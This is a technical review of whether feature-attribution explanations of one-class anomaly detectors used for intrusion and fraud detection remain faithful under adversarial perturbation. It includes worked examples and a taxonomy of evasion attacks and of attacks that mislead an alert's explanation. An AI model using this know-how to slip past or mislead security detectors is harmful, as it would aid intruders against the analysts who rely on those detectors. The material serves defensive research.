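# Do Explanations of One-Class Anomaly Detectors Stay Faithful Under Adversarial Perturbation?

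## What does a one-class anomaly detector decide, and what does an explanation of its alert say?

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that differ considerably from what is considered normal. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, factories to find damaged parts, and network operators to find intruders. A one-class anomaly detector is a model trained entirely or almost entirely on normal data. It computes an anomaly score for each new input, which is higher the less the input resembles the normal data. When the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alert.

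An alert alone gives an analyst little information, so researchers have developed methods that explain it by identifying the features, image regions or past examples behind the score. In fraud and intrusion detection, however, whoever produced the input may have reason to disguise it. A small deliberate change to an input can alter the score and the explanation. Whether the explanation still describes the detector's decision after such a change depends a good deal on how the detector computes its score and on the kind of explanation.

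### From normal traffic to an alert

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies as inputs that lie where the distribution of normal inputs has low density. Except in a few special cases, that distribution is unknown, so a detector has to estimate the low-density region from samples. Many detectors compute a score $s(x)$ without estimating the density, and raise an alert if $s(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold.

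One example is *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018), a network intrusion detector small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi. For every packet, Kitsune computes 115 statistics about the recent traffic of the sender and of the connection. These cover 23 quantities, including packet size, packet rate and jitter (the delays between packets), each measured over five time windows from a tenth of a second to a minute. A lasting rise in jitter in a surveillance camera's traffic can mean that someone has inserted a machine into the connection and is reading the stream, even if the video itself is legitimate. Kitsune trains on traffic that its operators believe is clean and records the largest score it produces there. It then logs an alert whenever a packet's score exceeds that maximum times a sensitivity factor of at least 1.

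A threshold that draws the boundary wide enough to include everything normal avoids false alarms, but it also lets anomalies through, and there are few or no anomalies to test it against. The usual solution is to fix a tolerable false-alarm rate and then make the boundary as tight as that rate permits. Ruff and colleagues did this for thyroid disease with 3,772 patient records of six measurements each. They aimed for about 15% false alarms, got 14.8% on the test records, and missed no case. However, they tuned the detector on a validation set with nine known anomalies, and about 2.5% of the training records were unlabelled anomalies, an example of what "almost only" normal data means in practice.

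A classifier, by contrast, learns from labelled examples of both attacks and ordinary traffic and places a boundary between them. Mirsky and colleagues call this a closed-world approach and object that nobody can collect every kind of malicious traffic in advance. A one-class detector trains without attacks and has a single threshold, and an open-ended range of inputs might fall beyond it. *DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the question for a classifier is why an input belongs to the anomalous class. A one-class detector has learned nothing about anomalies, so the better question is why the input does not count as normal. Most explanation methods come from work on classifiers, and findings about them there may not hold for one-class detectors.

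### Three ways of computing the score

Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the training data in the smallest sphere that will hold them. The sphere lies in a feature space that a kernel defines, a kernel being a fixed function that measures how similar two inputs are. With $\phi_k$ for the mapping into that space, $c$ for the centre and $R$ for the radius, the score is

$$s(x) = \|\phi_k(x) - c\|^2 - R^2,$$

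which is positive outside the sphere. A parameter $\nu$ allows at most that fraction of the training points to stay outside, so that a few odd points do not inflate the sphere. The one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM) uses a flat boundary instead, the one that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin, and its score is $s(x) = \rho - \langle w, \phi_k(x)\rangle$, where $w$ gives the direction of the boundary and $\rho$ its offset. With the common Gaussian kernel the two methods are equivalent. In both, the boundary depends only on some of the training points, the support vectors. One can rewrite the OC-SVM score as $\rho - \sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i, x)$, a weighted sum of the input's similarities to training points, with a weight of zero for every point that is not a support vector.

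A fixed kernel does poorly when similarity in the raw values misleads. Pixel by pixel, a white cat can be closer to a white dog than to other cats. Deep SVDD keeps the centre but learns the mapping: training adjusts the weights $\omega$ of a neural network $\phi_\omega$ so that normal inputs land close to $c$, and the score is the distance that remains,

$$s(x) = \|\phi_\omega(x) - c\|^2.$$

This simple form has no radius, so engineers set the threshold afterwards from the scores. A network that sends every input to $c$ minimizes the objective perfectly but detects nothing, so designers have to add constraints that rule this out. The score is hard to explain because it measures distance in a space whose axes don't correspond to named features.

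Autoencoders take a third route. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version, the score is the reconstruction error,

$$s(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2.$$

The assumption is that a network trained only on normal data will reconstruct other data badly. This sometimes fails because some anomalies are easy to reconstruct. Kitsune, which belongs to this family, divides the 115 statistics into small groups, gives each group its own autoencoder, and passes the resulting errors to one further autoencoder, whose reconstruction error is the final score.

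No family of detectors performs best on every kind of data. Ruff and colleagues measured how well each detector separates normal from defective items in fifteen sets of photographs from industrial production, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. For carpet, a deep one-class detector scored 90.6, SVDD 48.7 and an autoencoder 36.8. For wood, SVDD scored highest of the three, at 94.1. All three families therefore have a place in practice, and we can infer little about explanations for one family from evidence about another.

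### What the analyst gets to see

In the camera example, a feature attribution would show the analyst the 115 statistics ranked by their share of the score. Jitter over the last ten seconds might rank first in this invented case. A plain autoencoder's score is a sum of squared errors with one term per feature, so each feature's share can be read directly from it. In Kitsune, the final sum runs over groups of features, so finding a single statistic's share takes further computation. General methods exist for detectors without such a sum, and Han and colleagues classify them by mechanism. LIME, for instance, fits a simple linear model to the detector's outputs around the input being explained. Other methods perturb features and record how the output changes, and a further group passes information from the output back through the layers of the network.

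Ruff and colleagues applied a method of this last kind, layer-wise relevance propagation, to a handwritten digit 1 in which they had inverted a vertical stripe of pixels on each side. Three detectors had caught such stripes without error, but their heatmaps of the responsible pixels differed. The map for a kernel density estimator, which scores an input by its distance from the training points, marked the stripes and also parts of the digit. The map for a deep one-class detector mostly marked vertical edges, and the one for an autoencoder had stray patches in the corners. Detectors that raise the same alerts can therefore have quite different attributions.

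A second kind of explanation compares the anomaly with a normal reference. DeepAID, the system of Han and colleagues, constructs the reference $x^*$ by solving an optimisation problem. For tabular data such as Kitsune's statistics it is

$$\min_{x^*} \; \|x^* - x\|_2 + \lambda \|x^* - x\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x^*) < \tau,$$

with every feature inside its valid range. The first term keeps the reference close to the anomaly $x$, the second counts the features in which they differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Counting terms are hard to optimise directly, so DeepAID works in rounds: it adjusts the reference by gradient descent, picks out the feature with the most effect, and resets all the others to their values in the anomaly. The explanation is the difference $x - x^*$. Our analyst would read that jitter stood at one value and that the alert would have disappeared at another.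 The reference only has to satisfy the detector, though, and nothing in the formula guarantees that any real traffic could produce it.

Example-based explanations point to training examples, prototypes or support vectors. The analyst might see the three stretches of past camera traffic closest to the one that set off the alert and judge for herself what is different. Some detectors already compute their scores from comparisons with individual training points. The score of a kernel density estimator, for example, can be written as a soft minimum (a smooth approximation of the smallest value) over terms of the form $\gamma\|x - x_j\|^2 + \log n$, one for each of the $n$ training points $x_j$, where $\gamma$ sets the scale of distance. Ruff and colleagues explain such a score with relevance propagation, which assigns it first to the nearest training points and then to the input features. Stopping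 after the first step would give an explanation by example.

For images, the natural form of explanation is an anomaly map, a grid of local scores that shows where the anomaly lies. An autoencoder's error at each pixel forms such a map. *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Images and Videos* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a surveillance system that builds a map from prediction errors, then runs ready-made object and action recognition on it to give the operator a description along with the highlighted region. Other maps come from gradients, and the detector FCDD outputs its map directly.

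Maps and attributions work less well when the anomaly is something missing from the input. For example, an entirely black image is an anomaly among handwritten digits because it has no digit, and Ruff and colleagues leave open what an explanation of it should highlight.

These explanations can also be built-in or post-hoc. A built-in explanation is part of the computation that produces the score, as with the per-feature errors of a plain autoencoder. A post-hoc explanation, such as one from LIME or DeepAID, comes from a separate procedure that runs after the decision and leaves the detector unchanged. Because the procedure is separate, its explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it disagrees with what the detector computes. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) gives the example of a credit card fraud detector that reacts to unusually high payments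 and new locations, while the explanation attributes the alert to the time of the payment, midnight. Faithfulness differs from correctness, which is agreement with the real cause, and from stability, which is staying similar under perturbation.

An explanation can be faithful to the detector and still mark something other than the defect. On the wood photographs, the best of nine detectors was a kernel density estimator, with a detection score of 94.7, but its heatmap for a plank with a liquid stain marked the wood grain. Ruff and colleagues then changed the kernel to blur out the grain. The new heatmaps matched the true defects slightly better, but the detection score fell to 87. That drop is decent evidence that the detector had relied on the grain, as the first heatmap indicated.

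### Perturbations, budgets and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input, chosen to alter a model's output or its explanation. The attacker submits $x + \delta$ in place of $x$. A perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the change, $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change to any single feature, while the $\ell_2$ norm limits the overall length of the change. For photographs, the budget is meant to keep the change too small for a person to notice. For network traffic, its meaning is less clear, because an attacker can change the traffic statistics only by changing packets, and delaying one packet changes several of Kitsune's 115 statistics at once.

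In an evasion attack, the attacker starts with an anomalous input, where $s(x) \ge \tau$, and seeks a perturbation $\delta$ such that $s(x + \delta) < \tau$, so that no alert appears. In an explanation attack, the attacker tries to change the explanation while keeping the decision the same. The analyst still receives the alert but may dismiss it or investigate the wrong machine.

How hard either goal is depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients to find the most effective change. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of detector but not its weights. When the detector's alerts are explained, it also matters whether the attacker knows the explanation method. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence or explanation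 method it faces, and it is generally a more demanding test.

An attacker has fewer targets to choose from against a one-class detector than against a classifier with many classes, where they can choose which wrong class to aim for. As Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, the attacker can only make a normal input look less normal, which causes a false alarm, or make an anomaly look normal. They ran white-box attacks on three lightweight image detectors for which drones were the normal class. Perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel, a limit that earlier work had used on classifiers, had only a mild effect. At a limit of 0.25, the detectors performed almost at chance, although the largest did somewhat better.

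This result seems fairly reassuring, because a shift of up to a quarter of the brightness range in every pixel is not small. Lau and colleagues suggest that the one-class task may be easier than telling many classes apart, but they did not test that. They also trained their detectors on birds and airliners as known anomalies, which makes the detectors somewhat like classifiers. A detector trained on drones alone might behave differently.

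## What would it mean for an explanation to stay faithful under attack?

Lau and colleagues tested whether their drone detectors still raised the right alerts under attack. It is less clear what a test of the explanations should measure, because researchers use "faithful", "stable" and "robust" for several different properties.

### Three properties

Let $E(x) = (E_1(x), \dots, E_d(x))$ be a feature attribution for the score $s(x)$. Some scores are sums with one term per feature, $s(x) = \sum_i s_i(x)$, as in a plain autoencoder. For these, an attribution is faithful at $x$ if $E_i(x) = s_i(x)$ for every feature, and the total gap

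$$U(x) = \sum_i |E_i(x) - s_i(x)|$$

measures how unfaithful it is. Most detectors have no such sum, so researchers have to estimate faithfulness by experimenting on the detector.

An explanation is stable under a perturbation $\delta$ if $d(E(x), E(x+\delta))$ is small, where $d$ is some distance between attributions. This definition does not involve the score, so a method that returned the same attribution for every input, with all the weight on the first feature, would be perfectly stable but useless.

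Judging whether an attribution is correct requires knowledge of the world outside the detector. Let $C(x)$ be the set of features that the real cause of the anomaly disturbed. An attribution is correct to the extent that its top features match $C(x)$.

An explanation stays faithful under attack if $U(x+\delta)$ remains close to zero, whether or not it resembles the explanation of the original input. If the attack changes what the detector computes, a faithful explanation has to change too. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp et al., 2019) gives the nearest published definition, which calls an explanation method robust if an adversarial perturbation cannot decouple its relevance values from the prediction. The paper covers supervised security classifiers and bases its robustness judgments on earlier literature, without running new attacks.

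### A detector small enough to check by hand

Suppose a detector adds up the squared deviations of three features from their normal averages and raises an alert when the sum exceeds 9. Each squared deviation is that feature's attribution, so $U(x) = 0$ for every input, attacked or not.

| Input | Deviations | Attribution | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | (3, 1, 0) | (9, 1, 0) | 10 | yes |
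| (a) Anomaly after one attack | (2.7, 1, 1.2) | (7.29, 1, 1.44) | 9.73 | yes |
| (b) Anomaly after another attack | (2.8, 1, 0) | (7.84, 1, 0) | 8.84 | no |
| Normal input | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | no |
| (c) Normal input after an attack | (1, 1, 2.7) | (1, 1, 7.29) | 9.29 | yes |

In case (a), the detector still raises an alert. The first feature still ranks highest, though its share of the score has dropped from 90% to 75%, and the third feature now ranks second, up from a contribution of zero. If the fault affected only the first two features, the attribution has become less correct, but it is still faithful because the detector added 1.44 to the score for the third feature. An explanation that stayed at (9, 1, 0) would have been stable but unfaithful, since its parts add up to 10 and the score is 9.73.

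In case (b), a much smaller change, 0.2 in one feature, removes the alert without making the explanation less faithful. The attribution of the new score is exact and ranks the features as before, but a system that explains only its alerts will never show it.

In case (c), the attacker makes a normal input look anomalous. The attribution assigns 78% of the score to the third feature, which the attacker changed. This helps an analyst who suspects tampering, but an analyst who takes the alert for a mechanical fault will look for a fault that doesn't exist.

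This detector is unusually convenient because its explanation is part of the score. A post-hoc explanation $E$ can diverge from $s$, and an attacker can try to increase that divergence, so that $U$ grows while the alert stands and the detector computes much the same thing as before. That would be a failure of faithfulness, and it does not happen in any of the three cases.

### When correctness stands in for faithfulness

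*Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) describes an image detector for logical anomalies, such as a wrong number of parts, and structural anomalies, such as damage. The paper calls the detector's explanations "largely faithful" because the type they give matches the true type for 73.8% of anomalies on average, but that figure measures correctness rather than faithfulness. The explanations may well be faithful, since they reuse the scores the detector combines to reach its decision, but if so, they are just as faithful for the 26.2% of anomalies whose type they get wrong.

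The opposite inference, that a detector used the wrong evidence because its explanation misses the defect, is also risky. *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024) compares LIME explanations of an autoencoder-based image detector with the true location of the defects, and concludes that the detector flagged some images for the wrong reasons. That conclusion follows only if LIME was faithful. Otherwise the detector may have reacted to the defect while LIME highlighted something else. DFKI, the German research centre for AI, treats annotated ground truth as a test of plausibility because annotations reflect what people expect, which may differ from how the model decides.

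Testing faithfulness by comparison requires knowing the truth about the detector. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) gets some of this truth by building autoencoders with known connections between features and checking the explanations against them. (SHAP divides a model's output among its features by a rule from game theory.) An easier and more common method is to alter a few features of a normal record and treat those features as the ground truth. *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* (2024) objects that this method ignores relationships between features. If packet rate and packet size normally rise together and only the rate is raised, attributing the anomaly to the size may be justified.

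That study instead uses digital circuits, creating anomalies by changing logic gates in four benchmark circuits with 5 to 14 inputs. An input counts as influential if flipping it changes the circuit's output. This gives a precise answer to compare explanations with, although binary circuits are very different from network traffic. Real anomalies usually have no such exact answer. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) uses as a surrogate the features that stand out when both normal and anomalous data are available. A detector trained only on normal data lacks that information, so a mismatch with the surrogate may come from the detector or the explanation.

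### Comparing explanations before and after an attack

Most attack studies measure stability, often from the features at the top of the list. If $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest attributions and $x'$ is the perturbed input, the Jaccard overlap is

$$J_k = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x')|}{|T_k(x) \cup T_k(x')|}.$$

Warnecke and colleagues divide the size of the intersection by $k$ instead, which gives higher scores for the same lists. Two lists that share half their features score 0.5 on this measure and 0.33 on Jaccard. Both measures depend heavily on $k$. In case (a), the Jaccard overlap is 1 for the top feature, 1/3 for the top two, and 1 again for all three. Neither measure reflects how much the attributions changed if the same features stay in the list.

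An overlap also needs a baseline. Warnecke and colleagues ran one black-box method, LEMNA, twice on the same PDF file, and some of the most relevant features in the first run received very little relevance in the second. They reserve the word "stability" for agreement between runs. LEMNA relies on random samples, so its feature lists change even without an attacker. Researchers studying such a method have to subtract this ordinary variation before attributing the remaining change to an attack.

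Rank correlation uses the entire order. Kendall's version counts the pairs of features that keep their order, $C$, and the pairs that swap, $D$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Case (a) has one swapped pair out of three, so $\tau = 1/3$. The weakness of $\tau$ is that it counts every pair equally. In a detector with 115 features, most attributions might be close to zero, and reshuffling them would lower $\tau$ even though no analyst would notice. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, a dissertation on attacks against explained classifiers, Noppel (2026) warns that top-$k$ overlap and Kendall correlation may also fail to meet the axioms of a distance. For example, two different attributions with the same top features have a top-$k$ distance of zero. Robustness proofs that assume a proper distance may then not apply.

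A third family of measures divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

$$L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\|E(x) - E(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}.$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018 that similar inputs should lead to similar explanations, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recounts. The corresponding measure divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs, and a function for which this ratio is bounded is called Lipschitz continuous. In the worked example, the ratio between the original and the attacked input is 1.8 in case (a), 5.8 in case (b) and 3.7 in case (c). Case (b), the evasion that left the ranking unchanged, is the least stable by this measure. When a single deviation moves from $z$ to $z'$, its square changes by $(z + z')$ times the distance. An exact attribution of this detector must therefore become more sensitive as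 the input becomes more anomalous, and the measure penalises it for following the score.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) summarises a similar objection for classifiers, that the original ratio ignores the model's internal behaviour and assumes that the model behaves similarly on nearby inputs. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) shows perturbed inputs that keep their predicted class although their internal representation has moved close to another class. It proposes comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the internal representation or in the output. This helps, but an attacker can still distort the result. If we divide the change in attribution by the change in score in the worked example, cases (b) and (c) both give exactly 1. Case (a) gives 8.3, although its attribution was exact, because the attacker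 raised one feature while lowering another and the two changes nearly cancelled in the score.

The choice of perturbations also matters. The index in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) averages the change in an explanation under small random noise, which is sensible for a factory with imperfect sensors. But an attacker looks for the worst case and needs only one perturbation that works. The average can be small even if a few directions change the explanation completely, so a good score on this kind of index is weak evidence that explanations will withstand an attack.

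Methods that improve stability may also lower faithfulness. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) proposes a smoothing method that slightly reduces the faithfulness of some image explanations on the usual metrics but raises it on metrics the paper introduces. The paper suggests this is because unsmoothed explanations pick up features that are fragile under noise. But if the classifier relies on fragile features, a faithful explanation should include them, especially since attackers exploit such features. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that the right balance depends on the task, with faithfulness mattering most for an audit and robustness for predicting how a model will behave in new cases. Investigating a single alert seems closer to an audit.

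### Why deleting a feature misleads

Removal tests avoid the comparison of two explanations. They check an attribution against the model by removing the features it ranks highest and recording what happens to the output. Warnecke and colleagues define descriptive accuracy as

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c,$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the $k$ top-ranked features and $f(\cdot)_c$ is the classifier's score for the class $c$ that it originally predicted. The faster this falls as $k$ grows, the better the explanation. On a classifier for Android malware, the area under the resulting curve was 0.446 for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients on the way from a baseline to the input, and 0.891 for SHAP. Lower is better, so the test separates the two clearly.

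A one-class detector scores a zero like any other value, and that value may be very abnormal, but the test treats it as missing information. Suppose each feature in the worked example averages 10 on normal data. The anomaly with deviations (3, 1, 0) then has the values (13, 11, 10). Setting the first feature to zero makes its deviation −10 and raises the score from 10 to 101, so the attribution fails the test even though it is exact. Setting the feature to 10 instead lowers the score to 1 and ends the alert.

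Noppel describes a related problem for classifiers. A model may never have learned how to handle a missing feature, so an input with a feature removed lies outside its training data and its output is unreliable. In one of his experiments, blacking out patches of portrait photographs made a classifier predict black hair disproportionately often. Unlike a classifier, a one-class detector is designed to give unusual inputs a high score, so the error predictably raises the score.

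An alternative to deletion is substitution, which replaces the suspicious value with a normal one and checks whether the score falls. The replacement can come from the normal average or from a reference like the one DeepAID constructs. Han and colleagues report how often such a substitution ends the alert as their label flipping rate. For sound recordings, *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces the highlighted segment with the detector's own reconstruction of it. Substitution can mislead when features depend on each other. A normal packet rate and an abnormal packet size may never occur together in normal traffic, so the score can rise even though the substituted value is normal by itself.

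Deletion does work when the input can be normal without the deleted part. *PROVEX* (2025) explains an intrusion detector whose input is a graph of events on a computer, with an edge wherever one program starts or touches another. The top-ranked edge in one alert ran from a web server to a command shell. Removing it cut the anomaly score by 78% and ended the alert, while removing edges of low importance had little effect. Most web servers never open a shell, so a graph without that edge is ordinary.

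*Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) evaluates explanations without changing the input. It reveals features one at a time to a simulated analyst, in the order the explanation ranks them, and counts how many the analyst needs to reach a given confidence that the input is anomalous. Because the simulated analyst is a supervised model trained on true labels, a low count shows that the explanation is informative about the anomaly, but does not show whether the detector used those features.

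In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) find limitations in both of the usual ways to evaluate an explanation, which are comparing it with an ideal explanation and testing how sensitive the model is to important inputs. For one-class detectors, it is probably sensible to use several measures and to state what value replaced each removed feature.

### Types of attack

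Published taxonomies describe mostly classifiers. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, sort ten common attacks by what the attacker changes, which may be the input, the training data, the model or the explanation method. With $g(f, x)$ for the explanation of model $f$ at input $x$, they write an attack through the input as

$$x \to x' \;\Longrightarrow\; g(f,x) \neq g(f,x') \;\text{ and }\; f(x) \approx f(x').$$

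The second condition is ambiguous for an anomaly detector. Cases (b) and (c) end with similar scores, 8.84 and 9.29, but only one is an alert. A study has to specify whether its attack preserves the score or only the decision.

Noppel classifies attacks by what the attacker wants to happen to the prediction and to the explanation. An ordinary evasion attack, which ignores the explanation, is "prediction-only" in his scheme. Four other types take the explanation into account:

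| Type | Prediction | Explanation | Effect with a one-class detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-only | attacker ignores it | attacker changes it | Misleading explanation, if an alert remains |
| Prediction-preserving | attacker keeps it | attacker changes it | The alert stands and the analyst looks in the wrong place |
| Explanation-preserving | attacker changes it | attacker keeps it | Evasion that would also pass a check of the explanation |
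| Dual | attacker changes it | attacker changes it | False alert with a misleading explanation, or a doubly disguised evasion |

In this report, "explanation attack" means the prediction-preserving type. The explanation-preserving type matters less for a detector that explains only its alerts, because an input that evades detection gets no explanation. It matters more if someone reviews the explanations of unflagged inputs, or if a defence uses explanations to detect attacks.

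Noppel also distinguishes attacks by the explanation they aim for. A targeted attack tries to produce the same explanation for every input, while an untargeted attack tries to produce any explanation far from the original. A semitargeted attack aims for an explanation that depends on the input, such as one that hides the region the attacker manipulated and leaves the rest unchanged. Semitargeted attacks suit an intruder well, since an explanation with one item missing looks less suspicious than a completely new one.

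These schemes leave out the analyst. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) put human judgement at the centre, comparing the model's output and explanation with the true class and with what a person would conclude. In one of their cases, the model is right but its explanation is misleading. In another, the model is wrong and its explanation fits the wrong answer, so the person trusts the mistake more. Case (c), a false alert with a perfectly coherent attribution, is close to this second case. They also consider ambiguous explanations, which would suit both the true class and the wrong one, and argue that only ambiguity can mislead an expert. Their framework is theoretical, and they did not test it on people.

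Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, distinguish attacks on explanations from attacks that use explanations to evade the model. After reviewing more than 70 publications, they report that most attacks on explanations assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method, and that explanations for graphs and time series have received little attention. Intrusion and fault detectors often work on these kinds of data.

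### What a robustness claim covers

A claim that explanations are robust has two parts, a set of perturbed inputs and a limit on how far the explanation may change across that set. Noppel builds a hierarchy of such claims. A common one, with $F$ for the decision, holds around an input $x$ if for every $\tilde{x}$

$$\|x - \tilde{x}\| \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; F(x) = F(\tilde{x}) \;\Longrightarrow\; d(E(x), E(\tilde{x})) \le \eta.$$

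Stricter claims imply weaker ones. For example, if the explanation changes by at most $K$ times the distance between the inputs, it changes by at most $K\epsilon$ within a radius $\epsilon$. Noppel found that different groups use the term "attributional robustness" for different levels of the hierarchy, some with the condition $F(x) = F(\tilde{x})$ and some without it. All the levels concern stability, so an explanation that never changes satisfies every one of them, whatever the detector computes.

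Comparing explanations only when the attack leaves the decision unchanged makes sense for a classifier. If an attack changes the prediction from dog to cat, there is still a prediction to explain, but it is a different one, so the explanation should change. For a one-class detector, however, this condition excludes every anomaly that the attack causes the detector to miss.

Scoring explanations only on the inputs that are still flagged after an attack can make a detector look much safer than it is. If an attack pushes 60 of 100 anomalies below the threshold, and 36 of the remaining 40 keep their top feature, a study that scores this way would report 90% stability. But the analyst would receive an alert with the original top feature for only 36 of the 100 anomalies. The 40 anomalies still flagged are also a biased sample, because they probably include those that were furthest above the threshold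 before the attack.

Faithfulness needs the same correction:

$$P(\text{alert and faithful}) = P(\text{alert}) \times P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{alert}).$$

Many studies report only one factor or measure something else in its place. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), which concerns classifiers, reports that an ordinary model for the Adult census data kept 87.6% of its top eight features under attack, compared with 92.1% for a model trained with the paper's method. It reports faithfulness for the same models separately, so readers cannot work out how often an attacked input received a faithful explanation. A study of a one-class detector would need to count those cases directly, along with evasions and, for attacks on normal inputs, false alerts.

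Noppel points out a further difficulty for defenders. A guarantee that explanations stay similar only when the decision is unchanged gives no protection against a dual attack. A guarantee that they stay similar even when the decision flips requires what an explanation-preserving attacker wants. Requiring the explanation to change sharply whenever the decision flips would solve that problem, but it would help a dual attacker who is content with any changed explanation.

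## How can a small perturbation change which features are blamed?

Many post-hoc attributions rely on the gradient of the score, which measures how fast the score changes with each feature. A small perturbation can change the gradient completely while hardly changing the score. An attacker can therefore alter the ranking of the features behind an alert without removing the alert.

### A steady score with an unsteady gradient

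For a small perturbation $\delta$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \nabla s(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \nabla s(x+\delta) \approx \nabla s(x) + H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score at $x$. If $\delta$ is orthogonal to the gradient, the term $\nabla s(x)^\top \delta$ vanishes. Suppose that $\delta$ has length $\varepsilon$ and follows a direction in which the score has curvature $\lambda$ (an eigenvector of $H$). The score then changes by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\varepsilon^2$ and the gradient by about $\lambda\varepsilon$. Halving the perturbation halves the change in the gradient but quarters the change in the score, so small perturbations suit this kind of attack well.

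Take a detector with two features, the score

$$s(x) = x_1 + 0.1\sin(20x_2),$$

and a threshold of 4. An input with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 0.0785$ scores 5.1 and has the gradient $(1, 0)$, so only the first feature appears to matter. If the attacker moves $x_2$ to 0, the score drops to 5.0 and the gradient becomes $(1, 2)$. The alert stands, but the second feature now ranks first. (The curvature at the starting point is −40, so the Taylor formula predicts a change of 3.1 in the gradient. The true change is 2 because the curvature fades along the way.)

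The second feature contributes almost nothing to this alert. No value of $x_2$ can bring the score below 4.9, while a normal value of $x_1$ would end the alert. To evade the detector, the attacker would have to lower $x_1$ by at least 0.9, more than eleven times the change that flipped the explanation. A score far above the threshold makes an alert hard to suppress but does not protect a gradient explanation from perturbation. If the ripple were a tenth as high and ten times as frequent, a perturbation of 0.008 would produce the same flip and change the score by only 0.01.

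Integrated gradients do much better here. This method averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\bar{x} + t(x-\bar{x})\bigr)\,dt.$$

When the score is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, the integral reduces to $s_i(x_i) - s_i(\bar{x}_i)$, the change in that feature's term between the baseline and the input. With a baseline at the origin, the attributions therefore change only from $(5, 0.1)$ to $(5, 0)$. The second attribution cannot exceed the height of the ripple, however steep the ripple is.

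This protection depends on the score being additive. In general, integrated gradients guarantee only that the attributions add up to $s(x) - s(\bar{x})$, and the split between features depends on gradients along the whole path. Consider a score in which the features interact, with a value of 0 at the origin:

$$s(x) = x_1 + 0.02\,x_1\sin(100\,x_2/x_1).$$

At $x_1 = 5$, this has exactly the same values as the first score for every $x_2$. An attack of the same size, further out along $x_2$, has a very different effect:

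| Score | Change in $x_2$ | Score value | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.0785 to 0 | 5.1 to 5.0 | (1, 0) to (1, 2) | (5, 0.1) to (5, 0) |
| With interaction | 5.105 to 5.027 | 5.1 to 5.0 | (1.02, 0) to (−1.01, 2) | (5.1, 0) to (−5.05, 10.05) |

The new attributions still add up to 5.0, as they should, but they assign more than 5.0 to the second feature alone. This score grows in proportion to distance along any straight line from the origin, so its gradient is the same at every point of the path and averaging cannot smooth it. Neural networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) behave the same way if they have no bias terms.

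### What the attacks on image classifiers found

Baniecki and Biecek credit the first adversarial attack on explanations to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly and explained each one with simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes relevance back through a network according to how far each neuron's activation differs from its value on a reference input. They then tried three attacks, all of which had to keep the predicted class. The first aimed to lower the importance of the top-ranked pixels, the second to move the centre of the attribution map as far as possible, and the third to concentrate the map on a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels moved the focus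 of the map to a cloud above the truck.

Random noise alone was enough to disturb the rankings. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly changed every pixel by plus or minus 8 levels, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. An overlap of 25% after an attack would be weak evidence that the attack did more than random noise does. However, the noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, while the attack on the centre of the map visibly moved it. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to attack, which fits the additive example, but they were far from immune.

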